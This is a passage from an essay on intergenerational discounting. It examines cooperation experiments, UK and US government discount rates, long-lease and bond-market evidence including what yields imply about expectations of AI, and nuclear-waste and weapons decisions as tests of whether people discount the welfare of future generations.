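Every group's failure is also consistent with the players giving future people some weight. To reach the target, a group had to give up €120 for €270 worth of trees. Players who valued each euro of trees at 40 cents would have valued those trees at only €108, so by their own standards they would have done better to keep the money.

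*Delayed gratification hurts climate change cooperation* (2013) reports that many players in the tree version paid at first. They could then see their group falling behind, and any further payment was likely to be wasted. This suggests some of them wanted to help but gave up because of the other players. Jacquet notes in Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* that the players were anonymous and could not punish or reward one another, so groups whose members cared about their reputations would probably have cooperated more.

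A second experiment, reported by Hauser, Rand and colleagues in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), separated concern for later people from distrust of other players. Five online players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group of five. If it took more, every later group got nothing. Players gained nothing by leaving units for later groups, who could not repay them.

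When each player decided alone, the group almost always destroyed the pool, even though most players were not greedy. The main cause was a minority who took far more than a sustainable share. In another version, the five players voted on how much to take, and each received the median vote. These groups consistently preserved the pool.

The decision rule can greatly change the pool's chance of survival, even when people's concern for the next group stays the same. Suppose 70% of people want everyone to take 10 units, and the other 30% want 20. If each of five players takes what they want, the pool survives only when all five want 10, which has a 17% chance. If the median vote decides, only three need to want 10, and the chance rises to 84%.

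Voting worked only when it bound everyone. If two of the five players can ignore the vote and take 20 units each, the other three must limit themselves to 10 units in total to save the pool. According to Hauser and colleagues, a binding vote also reassures people who will restrain themselves only if others do. In a post on the Practical Ethics blog, they left open whether voting made more people feel responsible for the future or only gave confidence to those who already did.

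In the original game, players knew exactly how much they could safely take. Balmford and colleagues later ran a version in which players were unsure of the limit, as societies often are with environmental damage. Groups that voted still sustained the resource.

The game provides little evidence about impatience because the next group soon took its turn. It shows that a society can destroy a resource its successors need even when most of its members would rather preserve it, so anyone who inferred their discount rate from the result would greatly overestimate it. A dangerous technology may be a harder case because a vote in one country does not bind firms or governments in another, whereas players in a laboratory cannot leave.

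The stakes in the experiments are also much smaller than in a decision about a dangerous technology, which could make people look either more or less generous than they would be in that decision. Someone who will give up €20 for strangers might not give up 2% of their income for life, and someone who does not care about oak trees might care a great deal about killing people. The experiments are better evidence about which rule changes affect behaviour than about how much weight people give to later lives.

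### Whether patience predicts views on policy

If discounting drives political decisions, patient people should be more willing to support policies with distant benefits. *Measuring time preferences in large surveys* compares two measures of patience. In one, people divide real money between an earlier and a later payment. In the other, they say how willing they are to give up something today in order to benefit more in the future.

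Patience with money did not predict people's views on policy. People who described themselves as patient tended to support policies with long-term benefits, but they also tended to approve of a policy with no clear connection to the future, so they may have wanted to give answers that sounded good. These findings make it harder to explain public choices with discount rates from money experiments, although people's patience with their own money need not match their concern for other people's descendants.

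Gazmararian (2024), in *Valuing the Future*, compared new parents with otherwise similar people over time and found that having a child raised support for action on climate change by 4.3 percentage points. Two further experiments suggested that the increase came partly from parents looking further ahead. This seems at odds with Cropper's finding that parents of young children discount later lives more heavily. Both findings could hold if parents care most about whatever threatens their own children, whether pollution this year or the climate sixty years from now. Neither result suggests much extra concern for people born centuries later.

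The disagreement about AI offers another test, because people who want to build it quickly might care less about later generations. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When optimists and pessimists contradicted each other, it was mostly because they had different forecasts or different beliefs about cause and effect.

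The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people exaggerate the danger of AI, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system forever. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a mistake.

This is evidence that different values of ρ don't explain the dispute, but it comes from what people said in public on one podcast. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left about 43% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them from the rest of the argument. A guest who gave later generations little weight would also have good reason not to say so in an interview.

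## Official discount rates and long-run market prices

Governments publish the discount rates their officials use. Pure time preference makes up only a small part of the British rate, and American rates come from investment returns. But both countries' rules can give the harm from a distant disaster almost no weight.

### The British rate

Until autumn 2026, the Green Book, HM Treasury's manual for assessing policies, used a standard discount rate of 3.5% a year after inflation for the first thirty years. *Discounting* (2026), a supplement HM Treasury issued that February, lists the components of this rate.

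| Part of the rate | Value |
|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.5% |
| Allowance for catastrophe (L) | 1.0% |
| Growth term (γ of 1 × growth of 2%) | 2.0% |
| Standard rate (r) | 3.5% |

The 1% allowance for catastrophe is ten times the hazard rate that Stern assumed. If all of it were a chance of extinction, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting another century. But HM Treasury also uses it for natural disasters that disrupt a project, and for the tendency of projects to pay off most when people are already well off. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent study that HM Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom add that the 1% covers existential risk, individual deaths and obsolescence "in unspecified quantities". Someone appraising a measure against pandemics therefore can't tell how much of the discounting is for the pandemic risk that the measure would change.

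Britain's February rules set a rate of 1.5% for effects on life and health, which is lower than the rate for money. This rate keeps ρ and the allowance for catastrophe but omits the growth term, because getting richer does not make an extra year of life less valuable.

Both rates fall over time because the distant future is uncertain, a rationale similar to Weitzman's argument for a declining rate. The standard rate drops to 3% after year 30 and 2.5% after year 75, and the health rate drops to 1.286% and then 1.071%. Since 2018, HM Treasury has limited present-value calculations to 125 years, so a death in year 300 is left out.

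If a proposal has effects more than fifty years away, officials must also repeat the calculation with ρ at zero. HM Treasury attributes this test to the Stern Review, which concluded that pure time preference was not ethically defensible where a policy moves a lot of wealth irreversibly from the future to the present. The official guidance therefore accepts part of the moral case against discounting, but the test has a limited effect. At the standard rate, avoiding 1,000 deaths a century from now counts as much as avoiding 51 today. Setting ρ at zero raises this only to 77, while switching to the health rate raises it to 276.

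### The cut to 3%

In September 2026, Parashuraman reported for Reuters that HM Treasury would cut the standard rate to 3% to give transport, housing and social infrastructure projects a "fairer hearing". The government confirmed the cut in its October budget. It also promised to review the rate every five years, and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works.

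The cut does not reflect a new view about future people, because Freeman and Groom recommended leaving ρ at 0.5%. They lowered expected growth to 1.5%, raised γ to 1.25 and subtracted half a point for rare economic disasters:

0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

They rounded this up to 2% after comparing it with market yields, surveys and other countries' rules, and added 1 percentage point because most projects pay off least when times are bad.

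The risk of a rare disaster that makes people poorer lowers the discount rate, because savings would be worth more to them afterwards. If γ is 1.25 and consumption halves, an extra pound does 2.4 times as much good as before. A 1 in 275 chance of this each year therefore lowers the rate by about half a percentage point. The same chance of extinction would raise the rate by about 0.4 percentage points, because nobody would be left to spend the savings.

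Freeman and Groom also proposed a special rate of 1.5%, falling to 0.75% after year 75, for projects that help most when society is in trouble, such as pandemic preparedness and protection against the largest terrorist attacks. Instead of using the health rate, they would give health a money value that rises over time, perhaps by 2% a year, and discount it like any other benefit. If officials combined that growth with the special rate, avoiding 1,000 deaths a century from now would count for more than avoiding 2,400 today.

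Freeman and Groom recommended that officials analyse welfare directly for effects more than 125 years away, instead of applying a standard rate. They would also drop the test that sets ρ to zero and have officials report undiscounted costs and benefits by date, so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately.

A change in the official rate can change the reported value of a commitment even when the payments stay the same. Britain has agreed to pay Mauritius for 99 years under a treaty on the Chagos Islands. In UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), an MP asked how the new rate affected the cost, and a minister replied that the payments were still worth £101 million a year in today's money and that only their present value had changed. If the payments were the same every year, replacing the February rates with those the review proposed would raise that value from about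 £2.9 billion to £3.3 billion.

### American rates since 2003

The US Office of Management and Budget uses Circular A-4 to tell agencies how to analyse regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies should do two calculations, at discount rates of 3% and 7%. The lower rate comes from the average return on long-term government debt after inflation, and the higher one from the average pre-tax return on private capital. Agencies may add a third calculation at a rate below 3% if a rule has important effects on later generations. They discount health benefits at the same rates as money.

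In November 2023 the office replaced both rates with a single rate of 2%, again based on government debt, whose returns had fallen. For effects more than about fifty years away, the rate declined gradually, reaching about 1% after roughly 150 years. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to withdraw this version and reinstate the 2003 version, which brought back the rates of 3% and 7%.

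The table shows how many deaths avoided today would count for as much as 1,000 avoided later. Except where stated, it assumes the money value of preventing a death stays the same. The row for the 2023 rules approximates the declining schedule and keeps the rate at 1% after year 150.

| Rule | 1,000 deaths in 100 years | 1,000 deaths in 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| UK, February 2026: standard rate | 51 | Left out (0.4 if the last rate continued) |
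| UK, February 2026: health rate | 276 | Left out (33 if the last rate continued) |
| UK, February 2026: test with ρ at zero | 77 | 3.5 |
| UK, 2026 review: standard proposal | 78 | Separate analysis |
| UK, 2026 review: same, with the value of health rising 2% a year | 563 | Separate analysis |
| UK, 2026 review: special rate for disaster protection | 339 | Separate analysis |
| US, 2003 version: 3% | 52 | 0.14 |
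| US, 2003 version: 7% | 1.2 | 0.0000015 |
| US, 2023 version | About 150 | About 18 |

Suppose a regulation would cost $1 billion today and prevent 1,000 deaths a century from now, and an agency values preventing each death at $10 million. The present value of the benefit is about $1.5 billion under the 2023 rules, $520 million at a 3% discount rate and $12 million at 7%, so the regulation passes a cost-benefit test only under the 2023 rules. If the deaths were 300 years away, preventing all 1,000 would be worth about $15 today at 7%.

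An agency can also leave deaths out of a cost-benefit analysis without discounting them. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency would stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets limits on air pollution. If the lives saved have no money value, they add nothing to the cost-benefit total, even at a discount rate of zero.

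### What official appraisal covers

Most decisions to introduce a new technology never go through this kind of appraisal. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), British departments must appraise proposals that involve significant public spending, and should do the same for regulations. Circular A-4 covers only regulations. A government that wants to restrict a dangerous product usually has to calculate a present value, but a company that releases one with its own money does not. Safety rules tend to impose costs early and bring benefits later, so a high official rate makes them harder to justify. A high rate can therefore help a dangerous technology spread even if the company selling it never uses the rate.

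Even when officials carry out an appraisal, the discount rate may not determine which option ministers choose. Under the Green Book, appraisal is meant to advise decision-makers, who set the objectives. Officials discard options that do not meet those objectives, and keep "business as usual" only as a benchmark. If ministers have decided that the country needs a technology for its security, the appraisal can help them choose how to get it, but not whether to get it. Under British rules, officials are also supposed to consider risks, effects that have no money value, and who gains or loses, alongside the ratio of benefits to costs. An appraisal that discounts a distant harm at 3.5% therefore shows how officials compared the options, but ministers may have had other reasons for their choice.

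The Green Book also defines social value as value to UK residents. The UK has less than 1% of the world's population, so if a catastrophe killed everyone on Earth, more than 99% of the deaths would not count under that definition. Discounting at 1.5% a year would take about 320 years to reduce the weight of the deaths by as much. For global dangers, the choice of whose welfare to count may matter more than the discount rate.

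### Very long leases

People who buy property also put a price on benefits centuries away. In England and Wales, and in Singapore, some buyers get a freehold, which lasts forever, while others get a lease that may last from 99 to 999 years. The difference in price between a freehold and an otherwise identical leasehold is what buyers will pay today for the use of the home after the lease ends.

Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel compared such prices in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2015), using sales records from both markets and adjusting for differences between the homes. Leases with about a hundred years left sold for roughly 10–15% less than freeholds, while leases of more than 700 years sold for about the same. They concluded that buyers discount rents more than a century away at about 2.6% a year or less.

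If rents grow at g and buyers discount them at r, the share of a freehold's value that comes after year T is

e^(−(r − g)T)

With a discount rate of 2.6% and rents growing by 0.7% a year, a hundred-year lease should sell for 15% less than a freehold. If buyers discounted at 6%, the gap would be only 0.5%, which would be hard to detect. English law allows many leaseholders to buy an extension. This option makes a short lease more valuable and narrows the gap, so the true discount rate may be lower than the estimate.

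Buyers can apply a low rate to distant rents without caring about the people who will live in the homes. On the same figures, about 83% of a freehold's value comes from rents after the first ten years. A buyer who plans to move in ten years and has no interest in later generations will still pay for those rents, because the next buyer will pay for them. The rate also includes the risk of owning property, and it does not measure how buyers would value deaths. The sales took place before 2014, so they are not evidence of what people expect from today's AI.

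### Interest rates as evidence about AI

Bond prices are more useful for judging expectations about AI because traders revise them every day. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in a 2023 essay and a later paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, that people have less reason to save now if they expect to be either much richer or dead in twenty years. Borrowers then have to offer higher interest to attract savings, so either belief should raise long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation.

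They used inflation-linked bonds to measure real interest rates, and surveys of expected inflation in many countries to estimate them where no such bonds exist. They found that higher growth expectations went with higher long-term real rates, contrary to some earlier research. They could not test the effect of expected extinction in the same way, so this half of the argument relies more on theory. When they wrote the essay, thirty-year inflation-linked US government bonds yielded only about 1.5%. They concluded that traders did not expect transformative AI, whether good or bad, within about thirty years.

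In a standard model, the yield on a safe bond that pays out in T years is

−(1/T) × ln E[e^(−ρT) × (C_T/C_0)^(−γ)]

where C_T/C_0 is consumption at that date relative to today and E is the average over possible futures. Futures in which everyone has died contribute zero, because nobody can use the payment. The table shows yields for a thirty-year bond with ρ at 0.5%, γ at 1 and ordinary growth of 1.5%. "Fast growth" means 10% a year from year 20.

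| What traders expect | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|
| Ordinary growth only | 2.0% |
| 10% chance of fast growth | 2.2% |
| 10% chance of extinction by year 30 | 2.4% |
| 50% chance of fast growth | 3.1% |
| 50% chance of extinction by year 30 | 4.3% |
| Certain fast growth | 4.8% |

If traders were confident that AI would soon transform or end the world, yields would be noticeably higher. But a 10% chance of extinction adds less than half a percentage point, which could easily be lost among the movements caused by ordinary economic news. Low yields are therefore good evidence that traders do not think such an outcome is near certain, but weak evidence that they think the risk is negligible.

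Yields have risen since the essay. By 2025, thirty-year inflation-linked US bonds were yielding around 2.5%. In its November 2026 *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury*, the US Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee said that since August markets had come to expect a higher path for interest rates. It attributed this to stronger economic activity and the borrowing that goes with it, disrupted energy supplies, and the Federal Reserve's first rate rise. In Britain, long-term real yields were negative for much of the 2010s. Freeman and Groom report that by June 2026 they were 1.7% for ten years, 2.2% for thirty and 2.0% for forty. They think special factors, including the Bank of England's bond purchases, had held yields down in earlier years.

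In the model above, a rise of one percentage point in yields could mean that traders now see a 26% chance of extinction within thirty years, or a nearly even chance of fast growth. It could also have nothing to do with AI. Expectations about AI can also raise yields by leading companies to borrow heavily to build data centres.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for a more direct link in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by tracking US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, the fall means that traders came to expect slower growth, or thought extinction or extreme abundance less likely. It might also mean that workers who expected AI to take their jobs were saving more, which pushes yields down. Because there were few releases, other news could also have affected the average.

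None of this evidence separates concern for future people from other reasons to save. If both are saving for retirement, a trader who cares nothing about anyone born after 2050 may pay the same price for a thirty-year bond as one who cares equally about every generation. Even a correct market forecast of extinction would not show whether people thought extinction was worth preventing.

Basing official discount rates on market yields can also produce a version of the Paradox of Doom, in which fear of extinction makes measures to prevent it look less worthwhile. If traders came to expect extinction and this raised the government's discount rate from 2% to 5%, preventing 1,000 deaths a century from now would count as much as preventing eight today, down from 138.

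## Nuclear power, nuclear waste and nuclear weapons

Governments have made decisions about nuclear technology since the 1940s, and many of their documents are now public, so historians can check whether officials knowingly discounted harm to later generations.

### How long waste stays dangerous

Used reactor fuel contains radioactive substances that decay at very different speeds. Caesium-137 and strontium-90, which cause much of the danger at first, lose half their radioactivity about every thirty years, so about a thousandth is left after 300 years. Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half, and three-quarters of it remains after 10,000 years. A permanent underground repository may contain the waste for all of that time and leak only when the canisters corrode, by which time the people living above it may not know it is there.

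At the discount rates governments use, harm this distant counts for almost nothing. Suppose a leak would kill eight billion people a thousand years from now, and an agency values preventing each death at $10 million. At 3% a year, preventing all eight billion deaths is worth about $12,000 today. If the leak were 10,000 years away, the value in dollars would have more than a hundred zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. Even at Stern's rate of 0.1%, a million deaths 10,000 years from now count only as much as about 45 today.

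A government that followed such a calculation would spend almost nothing to contain waste beyond the first few centuries. Official policy, at least, has been very different.

### The Yucca Mountain standard

In 1987 the US Congress chose Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert about 100 miles from Las Vegas, as the only site to consider for the country's used fuel. A 1992 law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set radiation limits for the site based on the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. The academy reported in 1995 that the greatest risk might come long after burial. It thought scientists could assess the site's risks over about a million years, and saw no scientific reason to use a shorter period.

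EPA's 2001 rule stopped at 10,000 years anyway. Until then, the most exposed people living nearby could receive no more than 15 millirem of radiation a year from the repository, compared with the roughly 300 that Americans get on average from natural sources. After that there was no limit, so a repository whose canisters all failed in year 10,001 could have passed. Discounting gives people gradually less weight the later they live, whereas the rule protected someone born in 9,000 years as much as someone alive today and then dropped all protection at the cutoff.

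In July 2004 the D.C. Circuit (2004), a federal appeals court, struck down the 10,000-year limit because it was not "based upon and consistent with" the academy's findings. The court relied on the wording of the 1992 law, not on any principle about what the living owe to later people. The judges suggested that the case might have been different if EPA had started from the academy's advice and then adjusted it for policy reasons.

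EPA proposed a revised standard in 2005 that kept the 15-millirem limit for the first 10,000 years and allowed 350 millirem a year after that. Most commenters objected, and EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) cut the later limit to 100 millirem. The table uses EPA's estimate of the cancer risk from radiation. The last column is for a hypothetical village of 1,000 people who all receive the maximum dose.

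| Period after burial | Yearly limit | Yearly risk of fatal cancer | Deaths in the village |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 years | 15 millirem | 1 in 116,000 | One every 116 years |
| 10,000 to 1 million years (2005 proposal) | 350 millirem | 1 in 5,000 | One every 5 years |
| 10,000 to 1 million years (2008 rule) | 100 millirem | 1 in 17,400 | One every 17 years |

Gitlin (2008) writes in *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* that the US government had never before tried to regulate public health so far into the future.

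EPA treated the two periods differently mainly because of uncertainty. Over a million years the canisters will fail, but nobody can say when or in what order, so the calculated doses cover a very wide range. EPA thought it unrealistic to judge such calculations by the small differences in risk that it normally regulates. It added that other countries also rely less on numerical limits after about 10,000 years, and that international bodies recommend a limit of 100 millirem a year for the public today. People in the distant future would therefore get a level of protection that regulators already accept for people now.

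EPA accepted that there are obligations to future generations, but saw "no consensus regarding the nature of that obligation" or how long it lasts. The National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA 1997) had reached much the same conclusion when the Department of Energy asked it how to weigh present needs against later ones.

In *Comments on the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Proposed Rule* (2005), the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research objected to weaker protection for people who would get no benefit from the power stations that produced the waste. Vandenbosch and Vandenbosch asked why, if 100 millirem was protective, EPA had not used it for both periods. Uncertainty about when the canisters will fail does not make a given dose any less harmful to the person who receives it.

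EPA had a partial answer. Its rule assumes that someone will live where the contamination is worst and drink the water. Robert Fri, who had chaired the academy's committee, told the Senate that keeping this assumption while extending the period to a million years risked "excessive conservatism", and that a higher limit was one way to avoid it.

Whether or not the higher limit was fair, discounting at any familiar rate would have produced a far weaker rule. If EPA had let the permitted dose rise by 3% a year to keep the discounted harm constant, the limit would have passed 100 millirem a year after 64 years. After 300 years it would have exceeded 100,000 millirem a year, enough to cause radiation sickness if received all at once. Raising the limit from 15 to 100 millirem a year over 10,000 years corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.02% a year.

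The repository was never built. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008, but the Obama administration abandoned the project after long opposition from Nevada, a state with no nuclear power stations. According to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026), the United States still has no permanent place for about 95,000 tonnes of used fuel. The waste remains in temporary storage despite the country's million-year safety standard. This has less to do with how Americans value the distant future than with Nevada's voters not wanting other states' waste.

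### Equal protection in Finland and Sweden

In 1999, the Finnish government made equality between generations an explicit rule by requiring that buried nuclear waste never cause effects worse than people considered acceptable when it was buried.

Regulators can apply the principle that later people matter equally and still use different safety tests for different periods. EPA noted that, as of 2008, Finland limited doses to 10 millirem a year for at least several thousand years, and after that limited how much radioactive material could escape. Sweden required a full numerical analysis for the first 1,000 years and a study of various possible developments after that. Both countries thought, as EPA did, that forecasts of individual doses eventually stop being useful.

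Finland has also got much further than the United States. On 22 October 2026, 22 years after construction began, its government granted the world's first operating licence for a permanent repository for used fuel (eNCA, *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository*, 2026). The waste company Posiva will seal the fuel in iron and copper canisters and put them in tunnels 400 to 450 metres under the island of Olkiluoto. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reported that the regulator and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000.

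World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the licence covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. Posiva cannot start burying them until the regulator has made a final inspection, and it has given no detailed schedule. It expects to continue until the 2120s, then seal the tunnels and hand over responsibility to the state. Sweden began building its own repository in January 2025.

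Sari Multala, Finland's environment minister, called the safe use of nuclear power a "responsibility across generations". Finland also had more immediate reasons to act. A plan for the waste makes it easier to get reactors approved, and Finland's parliament approved a new reactor in 2002, a year after approving the repository. But a government that discounted welfare at 3% would not have needed 250 person-years of checking, because harm so far in the future would have counted for almost nothing.

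The Finnish case also suggests that people who care about later generations may still adopt risky technology. Finland adopted nuclear power and paid for a precaution, choosing to bury its waste in bedrock that is 1.9 billion years old. The community in Parfit's Risky Policy instead buried its waste where earthquakes might happen.

### The stated cost of Britain's clean-up

Discounting has a much more visible effect on how governments account for old nuclear sites. In Britain, a public body called the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) cleans up these sites. Each year it estimates the cost of all the remaining work, which will take until about 2145, and discounts it at rates set by HM Treasury.

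| Financial year | Cost before discounting | Stated liability | Effect of new discount rates | Effect of new cost estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | £121.0 billion | £234.1 billion | +£66.0 billion | +£3.1 billion |
| 2018/19 | £124.3 billion | £130.7 billion | −£107.7 billion | +£0.9 billion |
| 2025/26 | £271.7 billion | £114.5 billion | −£10.1 billion | +£11.0 billion |

In the first row, the discounted figure is almost twice the undiscounted one because the accounts of the NDA (2018) used a negative discount rate, −1.56% a year, for spending more than ten years away. The rate was negative because the government could borrow at the time at interest rates below inflation. At that rate, a £1 bill due in a hundred years counts as £4.82 today.

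HM Treasury then raised the long-term rate to −0.11%. The NDA (2019) reported that its liability had fallen by £103 billion in a year, although the sites were just as contaminated and the cleanup was expected to cost slightly more. In a memorandum to Parliament, BEIS, the ministry then responsible for energy, described such changes as non-cash costs.

The opposite happened in 2025/26, when the NDA (2026) raised its estimate of the undiscounted cost by almost £50 billion but the stated liability rose by only £2.3 billion. Higher discount rates cut the liability by £10 billion, and much of the extra spending was too far in the future to add much to it. Spending after the first twenty years comes to about £185 billion undiscounted and £46 billion discounted.

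Private companies' accounts work the same way. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* shows that the expected cost of dismantling its British power stations rose by €1 billion that year, to €20.9 billion, while the amount recorded for this in its accounts fell from €12.5 billion to €11.2 billion.

The NDA's rates follow borrowing costs and expected inflation, and would have changed in the same way whatever ministers thought about ρ. None of these changes therefore shows that anyone had begun to care more or less about future people.

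The figures may still affect decisions about when to do the work. The NDA says that tight budgets have forced it to postpone some jobs, which raises their total cost because the sites have to stay open longer. The immediate cause is its annual spending limit, but discounting makes the delay look cheap. At a rate of 2% after inflation, postponing a £1 billion job by thirty years lowers the stated liability unless the delay raises the cost by more than 81%.

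### Whether discounting helped reactors get built

The NDA's accounts cannot have influenced the decisions to build the plants it is dismantling, because the NDA has existed only since 2005 and many of the plants date from the 1940s to the 1960s. According to the NDA, the plants' designers did not plan for dismantling them or managing the waste, and left few records of how much waste there was. The designers do not seem to have estimated the clean-up cost, which would have been necessary before anyone could discount it.

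On balance, a high discount rate also discourages building reactors, because most of the cost comes at the start and the income arrives over decades. Suppose a reactor costs £10 billion to build, runs for sixty years and then costs £2 billion to dismantle. The table shows how much it must earn each year to cover each cost.

| Discount rate (r) | To repay construction | To pay for dismantling | Total |
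|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | £361 million | £12 million | £373 million |
| 7% | £712 million | £2 million | £714 million |

Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% saves £10 million a year on dismantling and adds £351 million a year to the cost of construction. A company or government that discounted heavily would care less about the waste, but would probably build a gas-fired power station instead of a nuclear one, because it is much cheaper to build.

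When Britain was privatising its electricity industry in 1989, the government had to keep the nuclear stations because investors would not accept the uncertain costs of running and dismantling them. Investors usually discount future costs more heavily than governments do, but they still considered these liabilities too large.

Britain opened Calder Hall in 1956 mainly to make plutonium for bombs, with electricity as a by-product. France began its large programme in 1974, after oil prices had roughly quadrupled. Both governments wanted something they thought they needed within a few years, and they would probably have built the reactors even if they had given full weight to people in the distant future.

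Waste was also neglected because the work was unappealing. Carroll Wilson, the first general manager of the US Atomic Energy Commission, recalled in 1979 that it had been messy and unglamorous and had done nothing for anyone's career. Some costs also fell on other people who were already alive. The Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 US law, capped a company's liability for a reactor accident, so its neighbours or the taxpayer would bear the rest.

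The best evidence that officials knowingly left a problem to their successors comes from the 1970s. In 1976 a British royal commission chaired by the physicist Brian Flowers advised against a large nuclear programme until someone had shown how to contain long-lived waste safely. Ministers approved another reactor, Sizewell B, in 1987. Britain still has no repository for this waste, and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority assumes that one will open in the 2050s. Discounting could explain this, but so could a sincere belief that engineers would solve the problem in time, or ministers' short terms in office, which end long before anyone can blame them. UK Government Investments, which advises the government on its stakes in companies, has recommended using lessons from dismantling old sites to advise on new nuclear policy.

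### The harm from not building reactors

Refusing nuclear power also carried risks, because countries that did so often burned more coal. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that air pollution from European coal power killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity. A large reactor produces about seven terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal for forty years would kill nearly 7,000 people at that rate, although modern filters would lower the number.

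Even a planner who set ρ at zero would have to compare those deaths with any that the reactor's waste might cause over the next million years. If the whole country's waste exposed a village of 1,000 people to radiation at EPA's later limit for Yucca Mountain, it would take about 120,000 years to cause 7,000 deaths there, and one reactor produces only a small part of that waste. A reactor accident could change the comparison, but Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen included past accidents when they estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution.

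Germany decided in 2011 to close all its reactors by 2022, but closed the last ones in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha calculated in a 2019 working paper that the closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal-fired power stations ran more. Burning coal also harms later generations, because part of the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for thousands of years.

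Someone who discounts future welfare heavily will disregard both leaks from a nuclear waste repository and most of the climate change caused by coal, and will mainly compare construction costs, accidents and air pollution. Someone who does not discount must also compare the two long-term harms, and the evidence suggests that coal's is greater. Many people opposed nuclear power partly for the sake of future generations. If they were wrong about which harm was greater, it was because they misjudged the risks, not because their discount rate, ρ, was too high.

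### Igniting the atmosphere

Scientists considered whether a nuclear weapon could cause a global catastrophe before they had built one. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen in the air, which could spread and burn the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the theoretical work, travelled to Michigan to warn Arthur Compton, his superior in the bomb project.

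Hans Bethe soon calculated that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, because the hot gas would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. A report that Teller wrote with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in 1946, the year after the first bomb test, reached the same conclusion for any temperature. It still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence was thin.

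According to an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the world was more than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that there had been any real chance. If the figure is right, Compton was a rare example of someone who set a limit on an existential risk before taking it.

This was a one-time risk, and the people taking it would have died with everyone else. Discounting could still have affected how small the risk had to be to be acceptable. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, a three-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of three years of all human welfare. For a planner with ρ at 3%, the expected loss is only about 53 minutes. Winning the war a few weeks sooner might justify losing 53 minutes but not three years.

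There is no sign that anyone reasoned this way. The physicists went ahead because they believed the catastrophe was physically impossible, and because they feared at first that Germany would build a bomb before they did. Their confidence is more open to criticism than the weight they gave to future welfare. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to have the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. The actual force was 15 million tonnes, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. A group that can make such a mistake should not be sure that the chance of an error in its other calculations is below three in a million.

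### What decision-makers knew about an arms race

Possessing nuclear weapons creates a continuing risk, which some scientists saw clearly before anyone had used one. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago physicists and chemists under James Franck sent the US government the Franck Report. It argued that America could not keep the bomb secret, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control much harder. The committee recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place instead.

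The report predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome America's lead and eight to ten years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. It is hard to blame discounting for the arms race that followed, because a harm ten years away keeps 74% of its weight at an annual discount rate of 3%, and most of the people who rejected the report's advice could expect to live through the arms race themselves.

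Senior officials did consider the longer term. In April 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, warned President Truman in a memorandum that the weapon might eventually destroy modern civilisation. Compton forwarded the Franck Report with a note objecting that it left out the lives that using the bomb might save. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would be like. Four days later, a panel of scientists that included Compton and Oppenheimer advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war, and reported that some colleagues thought using the bomb would improve the chances of lasting peace.

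Both sides were therefore making claims about later decades, and they disagreed about whether using the bomb would make a future nuclear war more or less likely. Compton may have been wrong, and a wish to end the war quickly may have made his argument seem stronger than it was. But the reason he gave concerned the future, so he was not claiming that the future did not matter.

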